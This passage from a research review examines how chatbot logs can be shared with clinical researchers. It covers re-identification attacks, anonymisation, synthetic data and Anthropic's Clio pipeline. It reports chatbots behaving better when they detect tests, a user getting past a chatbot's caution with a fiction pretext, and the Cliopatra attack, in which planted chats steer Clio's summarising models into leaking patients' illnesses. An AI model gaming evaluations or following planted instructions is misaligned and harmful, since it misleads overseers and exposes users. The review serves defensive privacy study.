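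Their count of what people disclose matters more for clinical research. Before any filtering, they found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Of the messages containing it, about 12% concerned mood, personality or mental state, and 1.4% mental health specifically. The 34.5% figure is probably too high, because they instructed the model to assume that a question was about the user unless the user clearly said otherwise. Disclosures were spread almost evenly through each history, with 52% in the first half, so a researcher who follows one user for twice as long should expect to collect about twice as many personal facts.

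Writing style can also reveal who someone is. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. The model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% when the commenter had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

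Recognising authors by their style works only on people whose writing the model has seen. When Claude Opus 5.5 rated an author as completely unfamiliar, it named the right person for fewer than 2% of texts, and for none of 91 stories. Most patients have never published enough for a model to recognise them, but someone who has posted about an illness in an online forum for years may well have. Deleting the posts would not help, because models already trained on them would still recognise the style.

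Rewriting hides style better than masking does. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) had an AI assistant rewrite three collections of text from before generative AI, then measured how often software could still match each text to its author. Heavy rewriting cut the success rate by as much as 66.5 percentage points for personal blogs and workplace email. It made much less difference for news articles, because the software could still identify authors by topic. Chatbot conversations are informal, like blogs, but they often have a distinctive topic too. A user who writes every night about the same custody dispute can be recognised from the dispute even after a model rewords the conversations.

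*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 27,218 messages from real conversations between ten people and an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. All ten consented to the release. Before publishing the conversations, the team used a language model to rewrite every message, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. They also replaced names with consistent substitutes and moved each person's dates by a fixed amount, which kept the gaps between messages exact. Clinicians could follow these users over time, which most anonymised datasets do not allow.

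Behnam and colleagues do not consider this complete protection. They write that removing identifiers "does not remove authorship", and that a team calling its data anonymised without measuring what authorship remains is relying on an assumption. Besides the conversations, their files include a profile of each person, built by a language model, with stressors, ways of coping and a summary in clinical style. A friend who recognised one of the ten would therefore get an organised account of that person's inner life. The terms of use forbid identifying anyone, but they cannot prevent a friend from recognising someone.

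### How well the defences worked

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their synthetic interviews, chosen from those in which at least one attacking set-up had already named the right person. The figures below therefore describe people who were already identifiable. Each figure is an average over 12 attacking set-ups.

| Defence | People identified | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
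| Masking named entities | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Deleting passages likely to help an attacker | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |
| Telling the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% | 0% |

Average results make the defences look stronger than they are, because a real attacker could use the strongest model or try several. After masking, 85.3% of the 143 people were still identified by at least one set-up. False details protected only 44 people from every set-up. Some models treated a false detail as a transcription error because it contradicted the rest of the interview, and still named the right person.

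Wen and Li trained a small model to find passages to delete, using records of earlier attacks. It learned to mark phrases of any kind that had led attackers to the right person. This worked far better than masking and changed less than 3% of the text. But they trained and tested it on the same kind of interview and against the same attackers, so it could fail on a new kind of transcript or against a new model.

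Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy gave the lowest average, but this is the least useful of the six results for a company deciding whether to release data, because anyone who wanted to identify a patient would leave the instruction out. Its effect also varied widely. Two set-ups named nobody correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more people with the instruction than without it. When a model withheld the name, it still described the person in 58% of cases. One response declined to name a research fellow but gave the person's field, two institutions and type of post, which would be enough to find the name.

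In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested rewriting on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They cleaned each interview in several ways, then used three models to try to identify the interviewees from the results. To measure how much research value survived, they paired facts about each interviewee with facts about what the interviewee said, and asked another language model how many pairs a reader could still recover.

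| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Paired facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with the details to hide chosen for each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
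| Random word replacement, ε = 140 per word | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models. AURA, the team's method, first has a model with web access decide which details could identify the speaker. Other models rewrite the transcript until they can no longer infer those details, and the passages that changed become blanks. A model then fills the blanks in several ways, and the software keeps the version that reveals the least or, in a tie, the one that loses the least information. Rewriting with detailed instructions did worse than rewriting with short ones, perhaps because the detailed instructions also listed what to preserve, and the model kept details that could identify the speaker along with the useful ones.

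The last two rows use differential privacy, but with a separate ε for each word. Under the composition rule, a 1,000-word transcript at ε = 10 per word has a total ε of 10,000, so the formal guarantee is meaningless. The noise still stopped all three attackers, but it also made the transcripts useless to researchers.

AURA lost information mostly about the speakers. Its main versions kept at least 96% of the facts about what people said, but lost some facts about their backgrounds, along with the links between those facts and the speakers' opinions. A clinician reading a chat log treated this way might see that a user had described hopelessness, but not that the user was a widowed farmer. Age, job and family are risk factors for suicide, and are among the first details AURA hides.

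Human raters compared 122 pairs of original and rewritten text and judged 87% of the rewrites faithful. That rate is respectable for interviews about work, but in research on whether a chatbot handled a suicidal user well, unfaithful rewrites in about one case out of eight could reverse the conclusion.

The evidence for all of these defences is narrow. Tianshi Li is an author of all three Northeastern papers. Two of them attack interviews from the same Anthropic release, and the third copies the format of that release. Independent teams have yet to test AURA on other kinds of conversation, and its developers say it offers no formal guarantee.

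### How far the results apply to patients

A stranger searching the web would probably identify fewer patients than scientists. Most people who confide in a chatbot have no publication list, and no web page mentions their illness. Some do have a public trail, because a local newspaper reported their accident, a relative raised money for their treatment, or they wrote about their diagnosis online. Li notes that the risk also grows over time, because papers still under review at the time of the interviews will make more scientists identifiable once they are published. The same goes for anything a patient posts later.

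Other differences make patients easier to identify. Anthropic advised its interviewees to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. People in crisis get no such advice before they write to a chatbot about their families, homes and health. The interviews were also short (the synthetic ones modelled on them had eight rounds of questions), whereas a clinician studying how a conversation changes might need months of messages.

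The greater danger to most patients is somebody who knows them. A sister remembers the night of the overdose, and a manager knows who took sick leave in March and came back on reduced hours. Search engines don't hold these facts, so none of the experiments measured how much they would help someone identify a patient. One of Wen and Li's results suggests they would help a lot. Once the right person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person 91% of the time. Their main difficulty was finding the right candidate. A suspicious husband or employer already has a candidate and only needs to check whether the transcript fits.

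Defences designed against web search do little to stop people who know the user from recognising the conversation. Removing the name of a hospital and a job title makes a search harder, but a husband can still recognise an argument his wife describes. Hiding it from him would mean deleting the argument or replacing it with an invented one, and the argument may be what the clinician wants to study. Similarly, if a company disguises a transcript by swapping one drug for another, researchers can no longer judge whether the chatbot's advice about the original drug was safe.

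Wrong matches can also hurt people. When the right name came up in the search results but the model rejected it, the model named another specific person in 82% of cases. If the transcript were about a suicide attempt, the harm would fall on someone who might never have used the chatbot.

A published dataset also has to withstand models that do not exist yet, because companies cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and attackers can try again with each new model. On the 143 synthetic interviews without any defence, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people when it had web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Terra is also a larger model, so its later release may not explain the whole difference.

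Removing identifiers is still worth doing because it stops a researcher from recognising a neighbour by name, and careful rewriting defeated most of the searches in these tests. But the results are a reason not to rely on it alone, especially for data that anyone can download. Zaman and Garimella recommend keeping conversation logs in controlled environments, under agreements that forbid re-identification, and repeatedly testing what a model can infer. Li and colleagues advise telling participants about the remaining risk and trying several attacking models before any release. Companies could also ask volunteers to let a relative try to pick their transcript out of a set, to test whether people who know a patient can identify them.

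## Synthetic conversations as a substitute for real ones

A company could also publish synthetic transcripts that resemble users' logs, so that clinicians could read them without learning about any particular person.

Some synthetic conversations start from real logs. The company trains a language model on the logs and has it write new conversations, with or without differential privacy. Others use no real logs, and a language model plays the patient while a chatbot replies. *How to DP-fy Your Data* warns against the "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature. Text written from real logs can repeat what is in them. A simulated patient has no real record to leak, but may not behave like a real patient.

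### How the text is made

To generate synthetic conversations from real logs, a company usually takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on the logs, which is called fine-tuning. The model predicts each word of a logged conversation, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The company then prompts the model to write new conversations, such as one in which a user discloses self-harm. Because training rewards exact prediction, the model can memorise passages from the logs and repeat them in the conversations it writes.

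In private fine-tuning, the software calculates a separate adjustment to the model for each conversation, shrinks any that exceed a maximum size, adds them together, and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. This limits how much any one conversation can change the model. Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, but generating text afterwards uses none. Clinicians could therefore try 20 definitions of "disclosure" on the same synthetic transcripts without any further loss of privacy.

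Private evolution leaves the model unchanged and selects from what it writes. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A model that has not seen the private data writes a first batch of samples from a general prompt.
2. The model writes variations of those samples.
3. Each real record votes for the variation most similar to it.
4. The software adds noise to the vote counts and uses them to choose the next batch.
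5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds.

Only the noisy votes carry information out of the real logs.

To simulate a patient, researchers write a persona with an age, a history and a problem, and instruct a language model to answer as that person. This simulated patient and the chatbot under test then exchange messages for a fixed number of turns. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that language models given only a persona often fail to stay consistent or to resist help in a believable way. The study therefore added a model of the patient's thoughts and feelings that changes during the conversation.

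### What leaks from text written from real records

In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues tested whether someone who sees only synthetic text can tell which records were used to produce it. They fine-tuned a model on film reviews or news articles plus about 500 planted texts, each repeated 12 times. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset of the same size. The attacker's best method was to count pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and check how well they matched a planted text. It scored 0.62 to 0.74 for film reviews and 0.65 to 0.68 for news, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty.

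An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model scored 0.91 to 0.999. A company that trains a generator on users' logs should therefore publish only the synthetic text and keep the model private. The synthetic text contained almost no long copied passages, so a company that searched it for copied sentences could have missed the leak.

These figures describe a bad case, because the attacker had four comparison models trained on nearly the same data and few real records appear 12 times. But users who return to a chatbot every night with the same story come closer to that than most people. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) also notes that models can memorise near-copies.

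Results for medical records are similar. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, generated synthetic hospital discharge notes after training on 122,000 real ones. They added five invented sets of personal details to the training data, each repeated 100 times. Three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes without differential privacy, and none did at ε = 8. The test used only five sets of details, and word-for-word copying is only one way they can leak. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) criticises earlier tests for focusing mainly on copied text and membership (whether a record was in the training data), and also measures whether a model discloses a patient's diagnosis in other words.

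Zhao and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, compared several defences on 5,000 artificial patient records. They added 100 more, each with a made-up drug name, and measured how readily a model trained on the records would predict the made-up name. Removing names and addresses gave little protection, because a drug name doesn't look like an identifier. Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 leaked much less, but the model learned less about medical records in general.

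The best balance came from having a language model rewrite every record before training, with instructions to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones. This gives no formal privacy guarantee, and it removes information that a clinician may need. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay is taking a made-up drug. The rewritten record puts the patient on imatinib, a leukaemia drug, which would mislead someone studying unusual drug reactions.

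### Whether findings from synthetic text hold for real text

The most direct test of synthetic data is to run the same analysis on it and on real data. Wu and colleagues trained software to sort discharge notes into 20 broad groups of diagnoses, once with real notes and once with synthetic ones, then tested both versions on real notes. They reported one score for overall accuracy and another that gives rare groups the same weight as common ones.

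| Notes used for training | Overall score (out of 100) | Score with all groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 57.0 | 30.8 |
| Synthetic, no privacy noise | 49.2 | 21.9 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 52.3 | 26.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 51.9 | 23.1 |

Every synthetic set did worse than the real notes, and the loss was proportionally larger when rare groups counted as much as common ones. The order of the synthetic sets makes little sense, since adding noise should not improve the results. The test used 204 notes, so much of the difference between those sets is probably chance.

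Their method generated each note section by section from a list of medical terms and kept the most fluent of several drafts. Physicians preferred its notes to those from private evolution by a wide margin. Two physicians each checked 20 notes for errors, and one found no clinical problem in 45% of them. The errors they reported included conflicting medications and a note that classed omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as an antibiotic. Errors like these would carry over into a study of prescribing that used the notes, and the fluent writing makes them easy to miss.

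Therapy sessions are more like chatbot logs than discharge notes are. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure therapy with 200 that a language model wrote from clinical guidelines. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient recounts the traumatic memory until it causes less distress. Speakers took turns similarly in both sets, but a turn averaged 69 words in the real sessions and 23 in the synthetic ones. Turn length also varied about seven times as much in the real sessions, where patients sometimes spoke for a long time.

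A manual review, checked by a licensed psychotherapist, found mistakes that the automatic measures missed. Some synthetic therapists let the client avoid the memory or interrupted it with praise. The statistics on clinical content are less clear than BN and colleagues suggest. They treat very small p-values as evidence that the synthetic sessions matched the real ones, but in a test for differences, a small p-value usually indicates that the two differ. Read that way, seven of the ten clinical measures differed, and the changes in distress that they describe as poorly captured are among the three with no clear difference.

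Seven experienced therapists had earlier rated two transcripts from the same synthetic collection, and *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (2025) concludes from their ratings that the transcripts captured the core of the therapy. Therapists can recognise a plausible session, but two transcripts are too few to show whether 200 of them vary as real sessions do.

### Simulated patients

Ratings of single conversations are the best evidence in favour of simulated patients. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 people rated 488 simulated exchanges for realism and gave an average of 4.15 out of 5. They called only 1% clearly artificial. Their agreement was modest, with a correlation of 0.41 between two people rating the same item. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, points out that nobody has settled what the simulated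 chats should resemble. Clinicians know therapy sessions best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared whole collections of conversations instead. It used about 1,000 real conversations in which users asked chatbots for help with a task, 62 of them about mental health. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks. Some had a generic persona ("a human user"), and others had one written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. A separate model, UserLM, was fine-tuned on real users' messages. The mismatch scores below run from 0 (the same mix of behaviour as real users) to 100 (no overlap).

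| User | Words written per conversation | Mismatch in feedback to the chatbot | Mismatch in personal details revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, specific persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, specific persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Simulated users praised the chatbot more, expressed more joy and volunteered more about their lives than real users did. Each conversation may look plausible even when the collection contains far too many articulate, satisfied people. A chatbot that responds well to these users could still fail someone who types a short, angry message and leaves.

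Simulated users revealed personal details even less realistically when given more specific personas, a problem for clinical simulations, which depend on such personas. UserLM came closest to real behaviour, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations, and building a similar model of people in crisis would require their chat logs. The Center for Humane Technology points out that checking any simulation has the same problem, because it requires comparison with the real transcripts that researchers lack.

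Automated scoring can add errors. In *PatientAct* (2026), a language model ranked the simulated clients differently than human raters did. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested chatbots on users with delusions and distress, found substantial agreement between automated and human scores on safety but only fair agreement on empathy.

Simulations are still useful for testing chatbots. The patient is invented but the chatbot's replies are real, so researchers can see how each new version responds to the same suicidal message without putting anyone at risk. The Center for Humane Technology points out that chatbots increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave better, which could make these results misleading. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* found no case of a chatbot recognising the audit, although one could do so without mentioning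 it.

*DelusionEval* (2026) also tests chatbots on real transcripts, from people who reported psychological harm. It gives a chatbot part of a conversation and scores its next reply. The main test uses at most 20 messages at a time, partly because longer extracts could not be reliably de-identified. Extracts that short can't show how a conversation changes over weeks, and the user can't react to the new reply.

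### Rare and undescribed courses of illness

Clinicians often want to study patients whose illness takes an unusual turn, but synthetic conversations tend to leave these patients out. Meeus and colleagues found that their model memorised best the strangest texts planted in its training data but reproduced them least, because ordinary prompts rarely lead to them. This helps protect the patient's privacy, but it also makes the case harder for clinicians to find.

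Differential privacy adds to the loss. Suppose five of 250,000 conversations follow a course that no clinician has described, and a company runs private evolution with 2,000 candidates. The average candidate gets 125 votes and the one closest to the unusual course might get five, so selection would drop it even without noise. If the company ran the procedure only on the 375 conversations with a disclosure, common subjects would no longer crowd out the unusual course, but five votes would be lost in the noise. Ten rounds of voting at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million need noise with a standard deviation of about 17.

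More data would make a rare pattern easier to distinguish from the noise. If each of the roughly 1.35 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning had one vote, 2,000 with the same unusual course would stand out clearly from noise of that size. But the candidates come from a model that has never seen the logs. Unless it happens to write something like the new course, the 2,000 votes will go to the nearest candidates, and the course will be missing from the result. A model fine-tuned on the logs can learn a pattern that nobody has named, if enough people share it.

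Some designs exclude rare cases on purpose. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* notes that differential privacy does not stop a synthetic text from closely resembling one person's unusual text. Its method therefore generates text only about subjects that many users share, and steers the output away from texts that few others resemble. This is sensible for a company studying what its customers want, but it would exclude a new kind of delusion until enough people had it. In Wu and colleagues' data, more than half of the discharge notes contained a medical term that appeared in no other note, so rare details are not limited to a few unusual patients.

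A simulated patient can show only what its designers put in or what the model learned from its training text. *Lost in Delusion* based its 30 personas on 40 cases that people had already noticed and documented. The paper acknowledges that its messages are stylised compared with real logs and that simulated users can't reproduce the full course of real distress.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that a scripted test is unlikely to include. The study covered 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the separate safety software missed it, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered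 crisis resources. The team also ran published tests, and on two of them nearly every chatbot had an almost perfect score, so those two could no longer distinguish good systems from better ones.

### Writing and debugging code

Synthetic logs are much easier to defend as material for writing and testing analysis programs. *How to DP-fy Your Data* lists developing and testing software among their uses. Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot mentions a helpline after a first disclosure, and how that changes over the next 30 days. Its program has to group messages by account, put them in order, handle time zones and deleted chats, find the first disclosure and count the replies. The team can write and debug the program on synthetic logs before the company, or a data enclave, runs it on real conversations that the team cannot see.

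For this purpose, the synthetic logs need the same file format as the real ones, but they don't have to match the real rates. A company could write them without using any real log, which would remove the risk of leaking real conversations. The company should also include awkward cases, such as empty messages, chats that mix two languages, an account with 3,000 messages in a week and a user who writes in code.

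The program's disclosure detector is harder to prepare using synthetic conversations. If it is tuned on simulated patients who write 2,000 tidy words, it may miss a real user who writes 150 words with spelling mistakes and no explanation. The team would need to set the detector's threshold on real messages that clinicians have labelled, and measure its errors on those messages before trusting any count.

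## Summaries produced inside the company for outside researchers

A company can also run the researchers' analysis itself. It keeps the conversations on its own servers and has a language model answer the researchers' questions about each one. It then gives them only counts and cluster summaries, in which a language model briefly describes each group of similar conversations. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with three outside teams, using a tool first called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights.

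### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline, which resembles Urania's in outline but relies on instructions to language models where Urania adds random noise.

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some facets are open, such as what the user asked for, and others require a score or a choice from a list. The model must answer open questions in at most two sentences, without names, places or other identifying details.
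2. Another program converts the open answers into lists of numbers and sorts them into clusters of similar answers.
3. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger language model reads 50 answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it. It writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description, again without identifying details.
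5. A language model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software deletes those rated 1 or 2. A 1 means that the text could single out a person or a small group, a 2 that it could identify a particular organisation or community, and a 3 that it might narrow the field to a few thousand people.

A language model can also screen the conversations first with a yes-or-no question, so that the pipeline covers only one subject. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US election to find conversations about politics and voting. Clio also tabulates the facets against each other, so a researcher can learn, for example, what share of a cluster's conversations were in Spanish. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

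Clio's developers chose several layers of safeguards because formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text. Liu and colleagues point out that the privacy of the result therefore depends on how the language models behave. These safeguards apply only to research. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the minimum cluster size and the privacy rating, and they can trace the results to individual accounts.

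### Anthropic's tests of privacy and accuracy

To measure privacy, Tamkin and colleagues applied the rating from step 5 to a sample of 5,000 conversations at three points in the pipeline. The model gave a 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations, to about 1.5% of the answers from step 1, and to none of the cluster descriptions. Almost all the descriptions got a 5.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the model that did the rating. The team tested it on 1,237 examples, including 630 cluster descriptions edited to contain invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. It classified 98% of the examples correctly, which is good evidence that it notices a name or an address. But the scale measures how many people a description could fit, and a description that fits thousands of people can still tell a relative something new about the person they have in mind.

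*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a cruder system on 3,000 artificial conversations, many containing planted strings such as invented email addresses. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted text that matched certain patterns, which stopped every leak. However, those patterns included the format of the planted strings, so the filter was set up to catch them. Clio doesn't quote conversations, so it should leak fewer exact strings than Mehta's first system. The safeguards also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, and a rare clinical pattern is most likely to be in one of the small clusters that were removed.

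Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some subjects and usually kept the more harmful ones. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects into the correct one of 20 categories. For concerning subjects, such as dangerous home medical procedures, it put 84% into the correct category. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to the model's evasiveness about such subjects. That evasiveness could also affect a study of self-harm.

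### The 2026 pilot

On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside groups had used the tool: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the tool could run. The teams tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions, and the company ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each team. Staff read every cluster description before passing on the results, and no outside researcher saw the conversations.

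Anthropic paid for all the runs and, where necessary, for the teams' trials on WildChat. It sampled only people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, not business customers. For METR's study of the programming tool Claude Code, it used only conversations from people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

| Team | Subject | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | People led the work in 72% of conversations. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved work that affected others or was hard to undo. Some difficulty slowed the user down in 49.7%. |
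| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | When Claude was warm, users were more positive. When it refused or disagreed, they pushed back. |
| METR | Time saved by Claude Code | Newer models appeared to save more time than older ones. |

The Oxford and METR results are preliminary, and both teams were still writing their papers when Anthropic announced the pilot. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results in full.

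None of the three studies was clinical, though Oxford's comes closest. Its result needs careful interpretation because the same language model judged both Claude's warmth and the user's positivity from the same conversation. If a friendly exchange led the model to rate both highly, a link would appear even if users' feelings had not changed. The cause could also run the other way, with cheerful users drawing warmer replies.

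The Stanford team scored tasks from 0 (trivial) to 3 (high stakes), according to how reversible they were, who would see the outcome and how much damage an error could do. Personal health and lifestyle averaged 1.19, below software development at 1.37. The category probably mixes many conversations about diet and exercise with a few dangerous ones, which the average hides.

### What Anthropic controlled

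The agreements let Anthropic object on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, the company's confidential information, and research accuracy. The teams could otherwise publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its method. It also published the results it had given the teams, so other researchers can analyse the same clusters.

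Anthropic says it shared most clusters describing misuse and edited or removed those that described how users got around its safeguards. In the results that staff reviewed, these clusters contained 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. The company told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. It also removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

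Each of these decisions has a reasonable explanation, but the rule about safeguards could seriously limit a clinical study. Suppose a suicidal user gets a chatbot to drop its usual caution by saying that the questions are for a novel. A clinician would want to know how often this works, but a cluster describing it could be removed. If 0.15% of conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning, matching OpenAI's figure for users, the part withheld from Stanford would be 28 times as large as all of those conversations combined.

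Critics complain that AI companies choose what the public learns about their products. Anthropic partly agrees that this is a problem, acknowledging that companies' published analyses often address their own questions instead of those of outside researchers. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit. Outside researchers chose the questions in the pilot, but Anthropic selected the three groups, all of which it already had a relationship with. It also drew the samples, paid for the analysis and had the final say on what to share. Meta kept similar control when its staff ran analyses for academics studying the 2020 US election.

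### What the outside audit tested

Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the cluster data that it planned to publish. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to try to identify users. Anthropic had described the likely attacker as a competent outsider with access to public information and the best AI models. Such a person might try to connect someone to a conversation, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, expose a small group such as one local congregation, or discover an organisation's unannounced plans.

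The lab managed none of these. It did trace one cluster to a popular open-source program, because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the program's text. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the program has many unrelated users, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

Anthropic also does not count it as a breach if a reader works out a hidden number by subtraction, unless that exposes somebody. In its example, the published figures for a cluster of 100 conversations put 70% at low frustration and 29% at medium, so the one remaining conversation must be high. If the facet recorded suicidal planning instead of frustration, the reader would learn that exactly one conversation in the cluster involved it. Differential privacy would add noise to all three counts to prevent this.

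The lab worked from finished results, so it could not test what happens when an attacker adds conversations before the analysis runs. Anthropic judged this attack possible but impractical. The company reveals the sampling period only after a study, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

### Cliopatra

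Annamalai and colleagues built the attack that the audit left out. Besides comparing Clio with Urania, they measured how much an attacker could learn from Clio alone. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations, adding 100 invented medical chats one at a time. The attacker knew each invented patient's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to find out the illness.

The planted chats join the patient's cluster because they resemble what the patient probably wrote. Their instructions lead Clio's language models to mention the illness in the published description. Because the planted chats count towards the minimum cluster size, a cluster with only one real patient can meet that minimum. Clio's first step helps the attacker because the small model often leaves the illness in its answer. The Claude model that Annamalai and colleagues used for this step did so in 49% of cases.

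The attacker named an illness only when a published description matched the known details.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Patients whose illness the attacker recovered |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% |
| LLaMA | 20% |
| Gemma | 19% |
| Claude | 17% |

The attacker was wrong once with Qwen and never with the other three. The widely quoted figure of 65% comes from the copy running on Qwen, whereas Anthropic uses Claude. The attacker's success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it was 26% among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that 2% is still serious, because those patients are fully exposed.

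In a test with five known symptoms, the attack recovered the illness from 163 clusters across the four sets of models, and the automatic privacy check rated none of them unacceptable. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and sex are common facts. In another version of the attack, the planted chats made the published description look like an ordinary request about something else. With Claude, this worked about as often as the original attack, so a human reviewer might miss it too.

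Annamalai and colleagues did not attack Anthropic's real system, and they told the company about the weakness. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk from attacks of this kind. It said it was exploring better filters in both summarising steps and tighter limits on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough without a formal guarantee. They also object that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack. They write that giving more researchers access means more people know a study's design, and those people or their friends may have a reason to plant chats. Clio's privacy then depends on how hard it is to insert very large numbers of conversations, and they cite Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 as evidence that malicious users routinely do this.

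Random sampling protected users in the pilot better than this exchange suggests. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000. The target's conversation then has only a 0.1% chance of being in the study, however many chats the attacker plants. The attacker would also need to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample.

A clinical study would lose most of that protection. To find enough disclosures of suicidal thoughts, the company would have to screen a large share of its traffic and keep most of the conversations it flagged. Those would probably include the target's conversation and planted chats on the same subject. The flagged set would also be much smaller than 250,000, and the attack worked best on small sets. On the other hand, an attacker might find it harder to get planted chats grouped with one target among thousands of similar conversations. Nobody has tested this.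 The company could reduce the risk by giving clinicians only counts from fixed categories, since a yes-or-no answer leaves no room for a planted description.

### Systems at Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

In a study published by Microsoft, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of the company's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Software removed details such as email addresses, and a language model labelled each conversation using only fixed categories: one of nine purposes, one of 30 subjects and whether the user's task was completed. The researchers reported only averages over more than 200 users.

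Between April and September, Copilot users as a group moved towards more complex tasks. But following the same people over time showed that individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the start. The same confusion could easily arise in mental health research. If the share of despairing conversations rises over a year, researchers cannot tell from a random sample of conversations whether the chatbot is making its users worse or more people in despair have started using it.

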